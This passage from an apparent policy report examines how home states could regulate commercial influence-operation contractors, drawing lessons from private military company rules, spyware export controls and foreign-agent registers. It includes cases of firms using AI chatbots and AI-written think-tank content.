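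It isn't clear which French body would take up the case. VIGINUM looks for foreign actors who threaten France's interests, and a French firm writing about Congo for an unknown customer may not meet either condition. The justice ministry does recognise the broader problem. Its February 2026 text on false information lists private entities as possible authors, alongside individuals and foreign states, and mentions fake accounts and electoral aims (Ministère de la Justice, 2026). But an offence that protects French voters may not cover operations aimed at Congolese or Brazilian voters.

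If French officials have responded to the LKM findings, their response has attracted little attention. Silence alone isn't a breach, particularly when no target state is known to have asked France for help. But by the standard Lecornu applied to Israel, France should at least find out who LKM's customers were.

### Turkey as the home state of BBS

BBS gives a target state more grounds for a claim. If deliberate lies about politicians can violate a state's rights, the Istanbul company's fabricated dossiers are more likely to do so than most of LKM's articles. Turkey almost certainly knew about the case after September, because Anthropic named the company and Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported it.

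Malaysia's public efforts have focused on the AI provider. By 12 September its communications regulator, the MCMC, was reviewing the matter and seeking clarification, while politicians called for a joint investigation (The Straits Times, *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA*, 2026). The government said in November that it had asked Anthropic for information (Tjekdet, *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda*, 2026). As of 23 November, the inquiry had made no progress because the MCMC was still waiting for an answer (Morden, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, 2026). BBS had sought a contract from the MCMC, so the inquiry may have to examine the regulator's own dealings with the company.

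Anthropic can supply prompts and account records, but Turkey is better placed to obtain BBS's contracts and bank statements. A formal request from Malaysia would make it harder for Turkey to argue later that it hadn't known enough to act. If Malaysia has made such a request, or Turkey has opened an investigation, neither government has publicised it widely.

Malaysia's claim could also fail entirely, depending on who the client was. A state that consented to something normally can't complain that another state allowed it. If someone with authority to act for Malaysia's government had commissioned the artificial views for the prime minister, Turkey could argue that those views didn't violate Malaysia's rights. Consent to the artificial views wouldn't automatically extend to the fabricated dossiers, and a political party or private supporter couldn't consent on the state's behalf. BBS's invoices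 might show who the client was, and Turkey can obtain them more easily than Malaysia can.

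## What does the regulation of private military companies teach?

Turkey could obtain BBS's invoices, but no international text specifies when a home state should ask for such records. Governments do have such guidance for private military and security companies (PMSCs), which sell armed guarding, training, weapons maintenance and similar services. A PMSC often has its head office in one country, a client from a second and its staff in a third, much like an influence contractor. The rules on PMSCs have had most effect where a government could withhold a contract or stop a job before it began. They had almost no effect on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, because its home state and its clients all wanted it to operate.

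### The mercenary treaties

Governments first tried to deal with hired fighters through treaties on mercenaries. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a mercenary as someone who meets six conditions. The person must be recruited specifically to fight in an armed conflict, must actually fight, and must do so mainly for pay well above that of ordinary soldiers. The person must also not be a national or resident of a warring country, belong to a warring country's armed forces, or be on an official mission for another state's army.

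A guard who only protects a building isn't a mercenary under this definition, and a government can exempt foreign fighters by enlisting them in its own army. A 1989 UN convention makes it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, and also covers people hired for a violent plot against a government. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has joined it. Posting fake comments for money isn't fighting, so these treaties don't cover influence contractors, even those who are foreign and well paid.

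### The Montreux Document

By the 2000s, private military and security companies (PMSCs) had thousands of employees in Iraq and Afghanistan, few of whom met the legal definition of a mercenary. In September 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater, working for the US State Department, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Iraq couldn't prosecute them because the occupation authorities had given such contractors immunity from Iraqi law.

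Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) started talks on private military and security companies in 2006. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and South Africa, agreed on the Montreux Document. About sixty states now support it. As the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) explains, the document isn't binding and creates no new law. It covers any firm that sells military or security services, "irrespective of how they describe themselves".

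The first part of the Montreux Document restates existing duties of three kinds of state. The contracting state hires the firm, and the territorial state is where the firm works. The home state is where the firm is registered, unless its main management is in another state, in which case that state is the home state. All three must do what they can to make private military and security companies respect the laws of war, and must be able to prosecute serious war crimes. A contracting state can't escape its own obligations by hiring a firm, and it may not give a firm certain jobs, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. The ordinary rules of attribution determine whether the state is responsible for what the firm's guards do.

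The second part lists 73 good practices. Before hiring a firm, a contracting state should check who owns it, what work it has done and whether it has a record of serious crime. The contract should allow the state to end it if the firm misbehaves, and should require guards to be identifiable while they work. A territorial state should license the firms operating in its territory, limit their weapons and tell civilians how to complain. A home state should decide which services its firms may export, punish those that break the rules and cooperate with investigators in the contracting and territorial states.

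Territorial states should "require" private military and security companies to obtain an authorisation, but home states need only "consider establishing" such a system. Governments were reluctant to promise to license their own exporters, even in the best-developed model for a trade of this kind.

### The Code of Conduct and its association

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, adopted in 2010, addresses companies directly. It limits their use of force, prohibits torture and human trafficking, and sets standards for recruiting and training staff. In 2013, companies, governments and non-governmental organisations set up the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to supervise it. Each of the three groups elects four of the board's twelve members, so the industry can't outvote the other two.

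To obtain certification, a company has an independent auditor check its management against a recognised standard and then gives ICoCA further information about human rights risks. ICoCA monitors members through their own reports and through site visits. Anyone harmed by a guard can complain to the company and can also ask ICoCA to examine whether the company's complaints procedure offers a real remedy. ICoCA can suspend or expel a member, but it can't order the member to pay compensation.

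### Switzerland: declare the work and wait

Switzerland turned much of this guidance into law through the Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013), in force since September 2015. A company must declare a planned service to the foreign ministry before starting work. The act covers companies and individuals that provide such services from Switzerland, and anyone there who runs or controls a company that provides them, even if that company is abroad.

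The declaration describes the work, the place, the staff and, where the ministry needs to know, the client. The ministry has 14 days to decide whether to open a review, and the company must normally wait before starting work. A review should take 30 days, though the ministry can extend it. The ministry must then prohibit any service that conflicts with Switzerland's security, foreign policy aims or neutrality, or with international law.

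Swiss law bans some work outright, with no review needed. Nobody in Switzerland may recruit, train or supply people to fight in a foreign war. A company also may not provide a service if it can expect the recipient to use it for serious human rights violations. Breaking either rule can lead to up to three years in prison, and failing to declare a service can lead to up to one year. If a company won't cooperate with a review, officials can inspect its offices without warning and seize material.

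The rules for private military companies that would be most useful for regulating influence firms concern the client. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Guidelines to the Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad (PSSA)* state that a company must find out who its ultimate client is, even if a law firm placed the order. It must keep the contract and evidence of the work for ten years, even if it closes, and show them to the department on request. The act also allows the department to share information about clients with foreign authorities that would do the same for Switzerland. Takedown records rarely contain this information. If Arland had such a law and it covered Harbour Lane, its officials could ask for the firm's contract with Belmark's ministry without first proving that the firm had harmed Corvia.

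The ministry has reviewed few of the declared services and prohibited fewer still, as these figures for selected years show:

| Period | Services declared | Reviews opened | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to December 2016 | 306 | 6 | 1 |
| 2017 | 457 | 18 | 2 |
| 2018 | 479 | 16 | 7 |
| 2019 | 478 | 26 | 2 |
| 2021 | 157 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 82 | 1 | 0 |

Both prohibitions in 2017 stopped logistical support for armed or security forces in the Middle East. FDFA's *2017 annual report on the implementation of the Federal Act* (2018) attributes one to the risk of human rights violations and the other to regional stability. The seven prohibitions in 2018 also concerned armed or security forces, and nobody appealed, according to FDFA's *2018 annual report on the implementation of the Federal Act* (2019).

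The two cases in 2019 went less smoothly. Both involved Pilatus, a Swiss aircraft manufacturer that maintained military training planes for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were then fighting in Yemen. FDFA's *2019 annual report on the implementation of the Federal Act* (2020) records that members of parliament responded with a series of motions about how the ministry was interpreting the act. A court later annulled the ban, citing the company's importance as an employer and as part of the country's industrial base, according to Swissinfo's *Pilatus can continue to work in Saudi Arabia and the UAE*. The judges held that the ministry should have referred the case to the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, which can make exceptions in the national interest.

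Declarations rose to 495 in 2020, according to save.ch's *Private security services provided abroad in 2020*, and fell to 157 in 2021, according to FDFA's *Private security services provided abroad in 2021*. The drop reflected a rule change rather than an equivalent fall in trade. From January 2021, companies no longer had to declare many services closely connected to exports that Switzerland already controlled. By 2023 declarations had fallen to 95, with no prohibitions, according to save.ch's *Private security services abroad*. They fell further in 2025, which the ministry attributes mainly to its narrower definition of intelligence work that year.

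Influence work is not on the Swiss act's list of services. The list isn't exhaustive, and the guidelines define "operational support" for armed or security forces broadly, so a Swiss firm that ran fake accounts for a foreign army during a military operation would probably have to declare the work. The same work for a foreign ministry or a political party would fit the act much less well, because neither is an armed or security force.

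Firms must declare intelligence work only if it involves information that isn't public. In one example from the guidelines, a Swiss firm must declare interviews it conducts abroad about a politician whose campaign a foreign company may want to finance. The firm apparently wouldn't have to declare anything if it created a thousand fake supporters for the same politician, using only public posts for research.

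### South Africa: ask permission first

South Africa passed the *Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act, 1998 (Act No. 15 of 1998)* after Executive Outcomes, a South African company, had fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. The Act prohibits mercenary activity and requires official authorisation for other military assistance. A company needs permission to offer its services and then approval for the agreement itself. In Switzerland, by contrast, a company can go ahead once the ministry has decided not to review its declaration.

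South Africa's *Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act 15 of 1998* took effect in September 1998 (South African Government, 1998). It applies to South African companies, citizens and permanent residents, and to foreigners who provide assistance from South Africa. SAPeople reports that this assistance can include advice, training, money, intelligence and recruitment. The definition also covers action aimed at "undermining the constitutional order" of another state, but only if the action is a military or military-related service. A fake newspaper is not such a service, even if it is used to attack an election.

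Prosecutions have been rare. In the best-known case, Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty in 2005 over money he had put into a helicopter linked to a failed coup plot in Equatorial Guinea. He received a fine of 3 million rand and a suspended prison sentence. Parliament passed a stricter law to replace the act in 2006, but the government never brought it into force.

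EWN's *Analysts say Russian military recruitment suspects should face more charges* (December 2025) reported that the act was in court again, with five people charged under it for allegedly luring South Africans to fight for Russia in Ukraine. An analyst quoted by Daily Maverick called the act a "paper tiger" with a terrible record of successful prosecutions.

DW reported that the arrests followed an interview with a man at Johannesburg's main airport as he returned from Russia. Recruiters for a war have to move people across borders, where officials may question them. Harbour Lane's staff could run a campaign in Corvia without travelling there, so officials enforcing a permit law for influence work would have even fewer chances to catch firms that ignored it.

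### Did the rules change what firms did?

It is easier to show that companies joined schemes and filed forms than that they behaved better. More than 700 companies signed the Code of Conduct in its first three years, when signing subjected them to very little supervision. Only about 135 became founding members of ICoCA, which charged fees and could inspect them. Some of the others may have closed, merged or stopped doing relevant work, but the drop suggests that many wanted the reputational benefit of signing without the oversight.

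Government purchasing rules gave companies a stronger reason to join ICoCA. Swiss embassies in dangerous places with weak state authority may hire only security firms that are members. In 2017 the company guarding Swiss buildings in a Caribbean country joined at the embassy's suggestion. A company in South America promised in its contract to join within a year, but its American parent refused, and the embassy kept using it for the time being. The Swiss foreign ministry still thinks the approach works, and FDFA's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026) says the ministry has persuaded a number of companies to join in recent years. The US State Department also made membership a condition of bidding for its main contract to protect diplomats.

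A rule that requires ICoCA membership for government contracts can fail if another government objects. In 2018 Pakistan's interior ministry ordered security firms, including the one guarding the Swiss embassy, to leave ICoCA or lose their licences. The rule also doesn't affect companies that don't want contracts from states that support the code. Nor does membership show how a company treats civilians, because a company can join to win a contract and change little else.

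The Swiss reviews are better evidence of changed conduct. In 2017 the ministry prohibited two services, and three companies abandoned other planned work after it opened a review. Between 2015 and 2019 it issued 12 prohibitions in response to about 1,700 declarations. The low rate could mean that the law discourages companies from proposing risky work, or that companies with risky work don't declare it.

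The second explanation is hard to rule out because enforcement against undeclared work has been light. In 2025 Swiss prosecutors penalised one person for breaking the duty to declare, after a complaint made two years earlier. The ministry filed two more complaints that year, one of which also concerned possible participation in a foreign war. These cases at least show that prosecutors can enforce the duty to declare without proving what the undeclared work did to people abroad. This would help against influence contractors because the effects of their campaigns are hard to measure.

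### Why Wagner stayed outside

Wagner operated in Ukraine, Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic, Mali and elsewhere, and none of these rules restrained it. Russia never joined the Montreux Document. Private military companies had no legal status in Russia, where working as a mercenary is a crime, so the authorities had legal grounds to prosecute the firm but no wish to do so. For years Yevgeny Prigozhin denied any connection with the group and took legal action against people who said otherwise, until he admitted in September 2022 that he had founded it. In June 2023, after Wagner's brief mutiny, President Vladimir Putin said that the Russian state had fully funded the group and had paid about 86 billion roubles in the previous year.

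Wagner's clients didn't push it to join a code either. Mali's military government wanted fighters, not certified guards for its embassies. UN human rights investigators reported that Malian troops and "foreign military personnel" killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022. Western governments identified the foreigners as Wagner. Mali was both the client and the territorial state, so the government that should have protected the victims had itself invited the foreign forces.

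The Montreux approach assumes that at least one of the three states wants to control the firm, so better drafting alone would not have brought Wagner in. Russia has no more reason to enforce a rule against a firm like the Social Design Agency, which works for the Kremlin from Moscow, than it had against Wagner. France, Israel, Canada or Turkey may have less at stake in a particular contractor, so the Swiss experience is more relevant to them.

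Prigozhin also sold influence. He financed the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 US election. A law based on the usual definition of a private military and security company could have covered his soldiers but would not have covered the agency's staff.

### The unfinished UN instrument

Some governments have wanted a treaty instead of voluntary guidance. In 2010 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to consider rules on PMSCs, including the option of a legally binding text, according to the council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group*. In 2017 the council replaced it with a group that was to prepare a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). States could therefore negotiate the content without first settling their main disagreement, which was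 whether the rules would bind them.

ICoCA (2025) reported that the group was discussing a revised fourth draft in April 2025. By its seventh session, the group had reached a revised fifth draft but had not agreed on an instrument. Geneva Academy's *New working paper identifies regulatory gaps in UN draft instrument* describes a study that found the fifth draft too weak on the spread of weapons. Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* proposed changes to cover the firms' growing use of surveillance technology.

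The Montreux Document took less than three years, partly because it was voluntary and mostly repeated existing law, while the UN talks have lasted more than fifteen years. Governments that want guidance soon on influence contractors would do better to start with a voluntary text, though Wagner shows that such a text can do little about an unwilling state.

### How well do the three kinds of state fit?

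| Montreux category | Counterpart in influence work | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting state | Hiring state | Checks on a firm before hiring it; written limits on the work | The state may be paying for the deception itself |
| Territorial state | Target state | Investigating complaints; cooperating with the home state | It never admitted the firm and has no licence to withdraw |
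| Home state | Home state | Declarations, client records and inspections | The work is mostly speech, and the firm may not be registered anywhere |

The comparison with PMSCs is weakest for the target state. A territorial state has usually allowed a PMSC to enter, or has at least accepted a foreign army that brought it. It can set conditions, cancel permits and expel the guards. Corvia never gave Harbour Lane permission to address its voters, and it can't expel the firm because the firm has no presence there. Of the 73 good practices, 29 are for territorial states, and most of those depend on an authorisation that a target state never gets to give or refuse.

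Sometimes the client is the target state's own government, as when Bolivia's interim government hired CLS Strategies. Such a government could set conditions for the firm, but it would be regulating a campaign aimed at its own voters, possibly for its own benefit. Mali was in a similar position with Wagner. The government's consent does not protect the people affected by the firm's work in either case.

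In principle, the comparison fits hiring states better, but their incentives are different. When Blackwater's guards killed civilians, they damaged American policy in Iraq, so the State Department had its own reasons to want better guards. A ministry that orders a thousand fake citizens is paying for deception, so asking it to monitor the contractor for deception would be pointless. The Montreux checks would be more useful to governments that hire a firm for legitimate work. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, could have asked SCL for a list of its foreign election campaigns before giving it a contract.

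Influence operations are also harder to detect and trace than the work of private guards, who carry weapons, drive marked or recognisable vehicles and leave witnesses. After the killings in Nisour Square, Iraqis knew within hours which company was involved. French investigators spent months tracing BlackCore and still couldn't name the people behind it. ICoCA's complaints system would be of little use to a Corvian reader, who would first have to realise that the newspaper was fake and then find out who ran it.

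The Montreux Document recommends that guards be identifiable, which does not stop them from protecting a building. The same rule would amount to a ban on influence contractors' main product, because a campaign is no longer covert if every fake Corvian carries a label naming Harbour Lane and Belmark.

The home state has the closest counterpart in influence operations. The Montreux definition starts with the country where a company is registered, so it doesn't work well for BlackCore, which is unregistered. The Swiss act is particularly helpful because it also covers individuals and people who run a firm from Switzerland. A similar rule in Israel could apply to BlackCore's managers if they worked there, and one in France or Spain could apply to the freelancers who ran pages aimed at the Sahel.

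Regulating speech needs more justification than regulating force. Most countries already restrict who may carry a gun or detain a stranger, so licensing armed guards is an ordinary extension of the law. People generally don't need permission to publish a political opinion, even if they are paid to or it concerns another country. The Swiss foreign ministry must prohibit security services that conflict with the country's foreign policy aims. If a ministry had the same power over political communication, it could stop a consultancy from helping the opposition in an allied dictatorship. A law on influence contractors would need a narrower test based on concealment and impersonation, and a court able to overrule the ministry, as a Swiss court did in the Pilatus case.

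A version of the Montreux Document for influence operations would also have less law to restate. The first part of the original rests on the Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, and on human rights law about killing and detention. In the new document, states could repeat the rules of attribution and condemn the spreading of false polling dates with some confidence. They would have to rely almost entirely on good practices to address fake citizens who express ordinary opinions.

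### From cyber mercenaries to influence contractors

The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, has come closest to extending the older rules to digital work. Its 2021 report to the General Assembly on "cyber mercenaries" argued that people who carry out cyberattacks remotely can be engaged in mercenary-related activity, and can count as mercenaries if they meet every part of the definition. A hired hacker who disables an army's communications during a war could plausibly qualify, but it would be hard to include a copywriter who creates fake voter personas in peacetime, because the definition still requires taking part in an armed conflict.

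In 2025 Switzerland helped organise a side event on the cyber activities of private military and security companies in conflicts, alongside the forum where states that support the Montreux Document meet. That year, more than 25 countries also backed a voluntary code of practice on commercial hacking tools. Both initiatives could cover a contractor that breaks into a politician's email, but neither deals with a fake newspaper that publishes the contents.

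No government or international body has prominently proposed a document like Montreux for influence contractors. Switzerland would be an obvious sponsor because it helped create the Montreux Document and has experience requiring firms to declare their activities. Its foreign ministry listed "hybrid influence operations" and the use of PMSCs among the main security concerns of 2025, but treated them as separate problems. A Swiss firm that sold only influence operations might still not have to declare them.

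## What rules could a home state impose on influence contractors?

The Swiss act may not cover firms that sell only fake personas. A home state that wanted to cover them could choose from six kinds of rule. All six exist in some form for other trades, and governments have tried several of them on commercial spyware, which private firms also sell across borders to clients who want secrecy. Many states also have rules on foreign-paid political work, but those rules mostly protect their own public.

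| Rule | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A firm needs a permit to do political work for foreign clients, and the state can withdraw it | A firm that sells deception may not apply |
| Export control | A firm needs approval for each foreign sale of a listed service or tool | The list has to leave out ordinary marketing |
| Ban on covert political work abroad | Running fake personas or news outlets in another country's politics for pay becomes a crime | The witnesses and victims are abroad |
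| Client identification and records | A firm must find out who is really paying and keep the contract, invoices and account lists | Somebody has to ask for the file |
| Public register | A firm publishes its foreign clients, its fees and its material | Firms can stay silent, and few people read registers |
| Purchasing limits | Government agencies refuse to hire firms that run covert campaigns for anyone | Many firms don't want government work |

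Unlike an export approval, which covers a particular sale, a licence covers the firm. Emma Briant, then a lecturer at the University of Essex, proposed revocable licences to the British parliamentary inquiry into SCL, arguing that they would also protect the industry commercially. The DCMS Committee repeated one of her examples, in which Cambridge Analytica had pitched for work to Lukoil, a Russian oil company, while its parent group was training NATO to counter Russian propaganda. A licensing official with both client lists could have asked about the conflict.

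A ban on selling influence operations abroad would resemble the laws against bribing foreign officials. The United States passed the first of these in 1977, and a 1997 convention spread them to most rich countries. The convention obliges a company's home state to punish the bribe even though the harm falls abroad. A home state would need to create a new offence for influence operations, because bribery laws don't cover fake personas.

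Rules on client identification would have to cover the people funding the work as well as the client named in the contract. According to the DCMS Committee (2018), Alexander Nix of Cambridge Analytica told an undercover reporter that many clients never wanted anyone to know of the relationship. The committee also heard that Christian Kalin, chairman of the passport consultancy Henley & Partners, had arranged for investors to fund much of SCL's election work, and that the consultancy would gain exclusive rights to sell passports in return. Henley & Partners denied directly funding any Caribbean campaign. If the committee's witnesses were right, a form that named only the political party as the client would have left out the investors.

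### Did Britain control exports of SCL's methods?

Brittany Kaiser testified to Parliament in April 2018 that SCL had to notify the government before using its audience analysis abroad. Her testimony suggests that Britain once applied a form of export control to an influence contractor.

The evidence for this claim is thin. The committee cited only Kaiser's testimony for it, not a licence or a refusal. A duty to tell the government is also weaker than a duty to get its permission. Britain's published control lists cover weapons and certain goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, but have no obvious entry for audience research.

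Kaiser may have been describing a duty to notify officials, which an employee could easily have called export control. SCL's security clearance had given it access to classified information about operations in Helmand, Afghanistan. Its contracts, or the rules on secret material, might have required it to notify officials before it used related methods in another country. The claim remains unproven.

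Even a real control on SCL's audience-analysis method would have missed much of what the firm did. SCL could run its bribery sting in St Kitts with an actor and a camera, without any audience analysis. In Trinidad and Tobago, according to evidence from the whistleblower Christopher Wylie, SCL organised political graffiti that appeared to come from young people. The client party then adopted matching policies and took credit for listening to them. Only a rule about deception would have let officials stop that work.

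### What the spyware rules achieved

Commercial spyware lets a client read a target's phone. Privacy International's *The UK & surveillance exports* refers to 77 British companies that sold surveillance systems under inadequate export controls or none. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export lists, agreed to control "intrusion software". Security researchers complained that the broad wording might require them to get a licence to report a flaw, and the members narrowed it in 2017.

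A control on software for running fake personas could use the same approach. It would fit BBS, which sold a whole platform, better than LKM, which wrote articles with a chatbot that anyone can buy. It would also need exemptions for research, since the NATO centre's investigators built their own automatic posting system.

Export licensing doesn't help much if the licensing state approves of the customer. Israel's defence ministry licensed foreign sales of Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli firm NSO Group, and several customers used it against journalists and opposition politicians.

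The United States put pressure on Israeli spyware firms from outside. In November 2021 it added the Israeli firms NSO and Candiru to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. In March 2023 President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Agencies therefore had to consider how a vendor's other customers used its spyware, as well as their own plans for it.

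NSO's business suffered after the listing. Within weeks the ratings agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its firms' cyber tools from 102 to 37. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. The listing wasn't the only cause. NSO also faced lawsuits from WhatsApp and Apple and a lot of bad press. Intellexa, a spyware group listed in 2023, was still active in late 2025.

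Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments, companies and researchers to agree on rules for hacking tools. Its voluntary code of practice for states, published in April 2025, covers export controls, vetting of vendors, government purchasing, oversight and help for victims. Israel was not among the first states to back the code.

A president can easily relax a purchasing rule made by a predecessor, and American policy had become less strict by the start of 2026. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had revived its contract with Paragon, a spyware firm founded in Israel, after the previous administration suspended the contract for review. American investors had bought NSO, though it was still on the Entity List.

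The purchasing rule is still the easiest part to copy for influence work. Britain's Ministry of Defence could refuse to hire any firm that runs fake newspapers abroad, no matter which client the firm runs them for. A trade blacklist would probably do less, because American export rules have generally treated online access to software, such as a chatbot, differently from shipping the software itself.

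### Who has to register now?

Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, people who do political work in the United States for a foreign client must register, file the contract and report the money involved. They must also file the material they distribute and label it with its source. Anyone who deliberately fails to register can go to prison.

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. She told the Justice Department's FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. The duty to register stayed the same, but a contractor who ignores it now has less reason to fear prosecution. Firms have continued to register since then, but their registrations don't show how many others have decided not to.

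Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme began in December 2018, and an Australian parliamentary committee found significant flaws in it in 2024. Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began in July 2025. EU rules on political advertising have applied in full since October 2025. They require a label naming the sponsor, and firms that prepare or place the advertisements must keep records for seven years. In the three months before a vote, firms can't sell these services to most sponsors from outside the EU. In 2023 the European Commission also proposed a register for firms that lobby or campaign for non-EU governments, but the proposal had not become law by the end of 2025.

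| Rule | Clients covered | Whose public it protects |
|---|---|---|
| FARA | Foreign governments, parties, companies and individuals | Mainly the American public |
| British scheme, general tier | Foreign governments and governing parties | The British public |
| British scheme, enhanced tier | Russian and Iranian state bodies, at its launch | Not limited to the British public |
| Australian scheme | Foreign governments, political organisations, and companies and people tied to them | The Australian public |
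| EU political advertising rules | Any sponsor | The EU public |
| Proposed EU register | Non-EU governments and bodies acting for them | The EU public |

Lawmakers wrote nearly all these rules to protect their own countries from being targeted. FARA's definition of political activities covers attempts to influence American officials or "any section of the public within the United States". An American contractor posing as Corvians wouldn't meet that definition, though the firm might have to register under a separate provision on publicity agents and political consultants. A French agency writing only for readers in Congo would fall outside the EU's advertising rules.

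The enhanced tier of the British scheme comes closest to a home-state rule. It covers any activity in Britain that a listed government directs, so a London firm running accounts that pose as Moldovans for the Russian government would apparently have to register. The firm could do the same work for most other governments without registering.

### What Piro's filings revealed

In August 2026, reporters found an Israeli-funded think tank in the American register of foreign agents. Piro, a New York media company, had registered on 2 June. Its filing, on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) and a companion form, contained details that takedown records almost never include. Piro's immediate client was Havas Media Germany, a Frankfurt advertising company acting for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro named two officials it dealt with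 and attached a $900,000 work order, which included $400,000 for video production and $100,000 for measuring results.

Piro's description of its work was much less informative. The form required Piro to "describe fully" what it would do, and Piro answered that it would provide strategic communications and media relations services and that its activities might include communications meant to influence the American public. It didn't mention AI or a think tank.

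In July Piro disclosed a second order, worth $100,000, for "fact-based" content on behalf of Israel's foreign ministry, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 7 August Piro began filing reports by the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month, nearly all with a question as the headline. Gault (2026) had three of them tested with an AI detection tool for *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The tool judged everything except the bibliographies to be AI-written.

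The institute's material was probably meant to reach chatbots as well as people. Its website had a file that helps language models process the site, and Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization" to shape how models describe a brand. ChatGPT cited Hanover in tests by Politico. When The Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether Israel's army was the world's most moral, Perplexity's answer relied heavily on the institute. Claude and Gemini did not cite it.

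Hanover is less covert than LKM's fake newspapers were. A notice at the foot of each page names Piro, and the institute describes itself as government-funded and avoids the word "independent". But Alice Lee, an analyst at the disinformation tracker NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that the site was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank". A reader could easily miss the notice, and someone who gets the same material through a chatbot may never see the page. FARA's labelling rule works best when the label stays attached to the material, as it does on a leaflet or film.

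The filings also don't name Hanover's researchers or show what else the $900,000 project produced. Responsible Statecraft reported that Piro had received that sum, but the filings show only the contract's value. One filed report by the Hanover Institute (2026) examined 50 contested assertions in media coverage and concluded that 30 favoured the Palestinian side and 19 the Israeli side. The Justice Department doesn't check whether such reports are accurate, so a reader who doubted this result would have to redo the count.

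Publicity didn't stop the project. A U.S. Department of Justice list shows that Piro was still filing material on 4 September, three weeks after Politico's story. By then, the filings were numbered up to 60. The Jerusalem Post counted over 30 new reports on each of two days in August. Piro may have put several reports in one filing, so the lower number on the list doesn't mean that it left any out, but an outsider would have to open every file to check.

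Reporters have used the register to find other contractors. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026), in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Israeli Money to Allies' Firms*, used disclosures to identify a group of businesses that Israel paid through Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes nine websites built for Israel by a company in which Parscale's firm invests. The team tested the content on an imitation AI platform to see what the platform would pick up. Shaw (2026), in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*, reported that another firm, Starboard, had registered for a $500,000 Israeli campaign days before the November midterms.

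The public learned of the Russians behind the International Burke Institute from OpenAI's ban (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026), not from a register. A filing like Piro's would help a target state prove who hired a contractor. But a client willing to appear in a public register is less likely to have ordered a campaign that breaks international law.

### Harbour Lane applies for a licence

Suppose Arland passes a licensing law to fill these gaps. It covers any firm or freelancer in Arland that takes money to influence politics in another country. Its main test is whether the audience will be misled about who is speaking. Harbour Lane has to apply, even with only twelve employees. An exemption for small firms would defeat the law's purpose now that they can use AI for so much of the work.

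After Harbour Lane gets its licence, a consultancy called Quayside orders 400 AI-run personas to comment on Corvian news sites in favour of Belmark's port lease. The law requires Harbour Lane to find out who is behind Quayside before accepting the order. The client is Belmark's governing party, not its foreign ministry. Corvia would struggle to treat the party's order as an act of Belmark, but the licensing rules apply to any foreign client.

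The firm then declares the project. If each of the 400 personas posts five comments a day, the network will produce 60,000 in a month, and an official who read 1,000 a day would need 60 working days to read them all. The licensing office therefore reviews the design of the network instead of the comments. It refuses permission because the comments would come from Corvians who don't exist. It doesn't have to decide whether the lease is good for Corvia, whether any comment is false or whether the campaign would change a vote.

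Harbour Lane could propose one automated account that carries the party's name and answers readers' questions about the lease. The office would approve this on condition that the firm saves its instructions to the model and a record of the posts. The party might well lose interest, because it wanted the comments to look like local opinion.

A less honest firm would declare only the open account but run the 400 personas too. If Harbour Lane did this, and Meta removed the network and named the firm four months later, inspectors could demand the contract, the invoices, the account list and the AI logs. Destroying those records would be an offence in itself, and prosecutors wouldn't need to prove any effect in Corvia. Arland could also give Corvia the client's name and bar both the company and its managers from the trade.

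The scheme works only if somebody detects the network. If Harbour Lane had never applied for a licence, had run an AI model on its own computers and had taken payment through a friend's company, the office might never have heard of it. But an honest competitor, a bank or a former employee would at least know which office to tell.

### Free speech and foreign-agent laws

Harbour Lane's staff have free-speech rights in Arland, even if their readers are abroad. In the United States, the Constitution strongly protects anonymous political speech, and courts have been sceptical of disclosure rules that discourage people from speaking, as The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* points out. A licence is harder to defend than a register because it requires speakers to get permission first. The Supreme Court upheld a FARA labelling requirement in 1987, but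 it might not accept Arland's law. An American version of the law would be safer if it relied on disclosure, record keeping and a narrow offence of paid impersonation for a foreign client.

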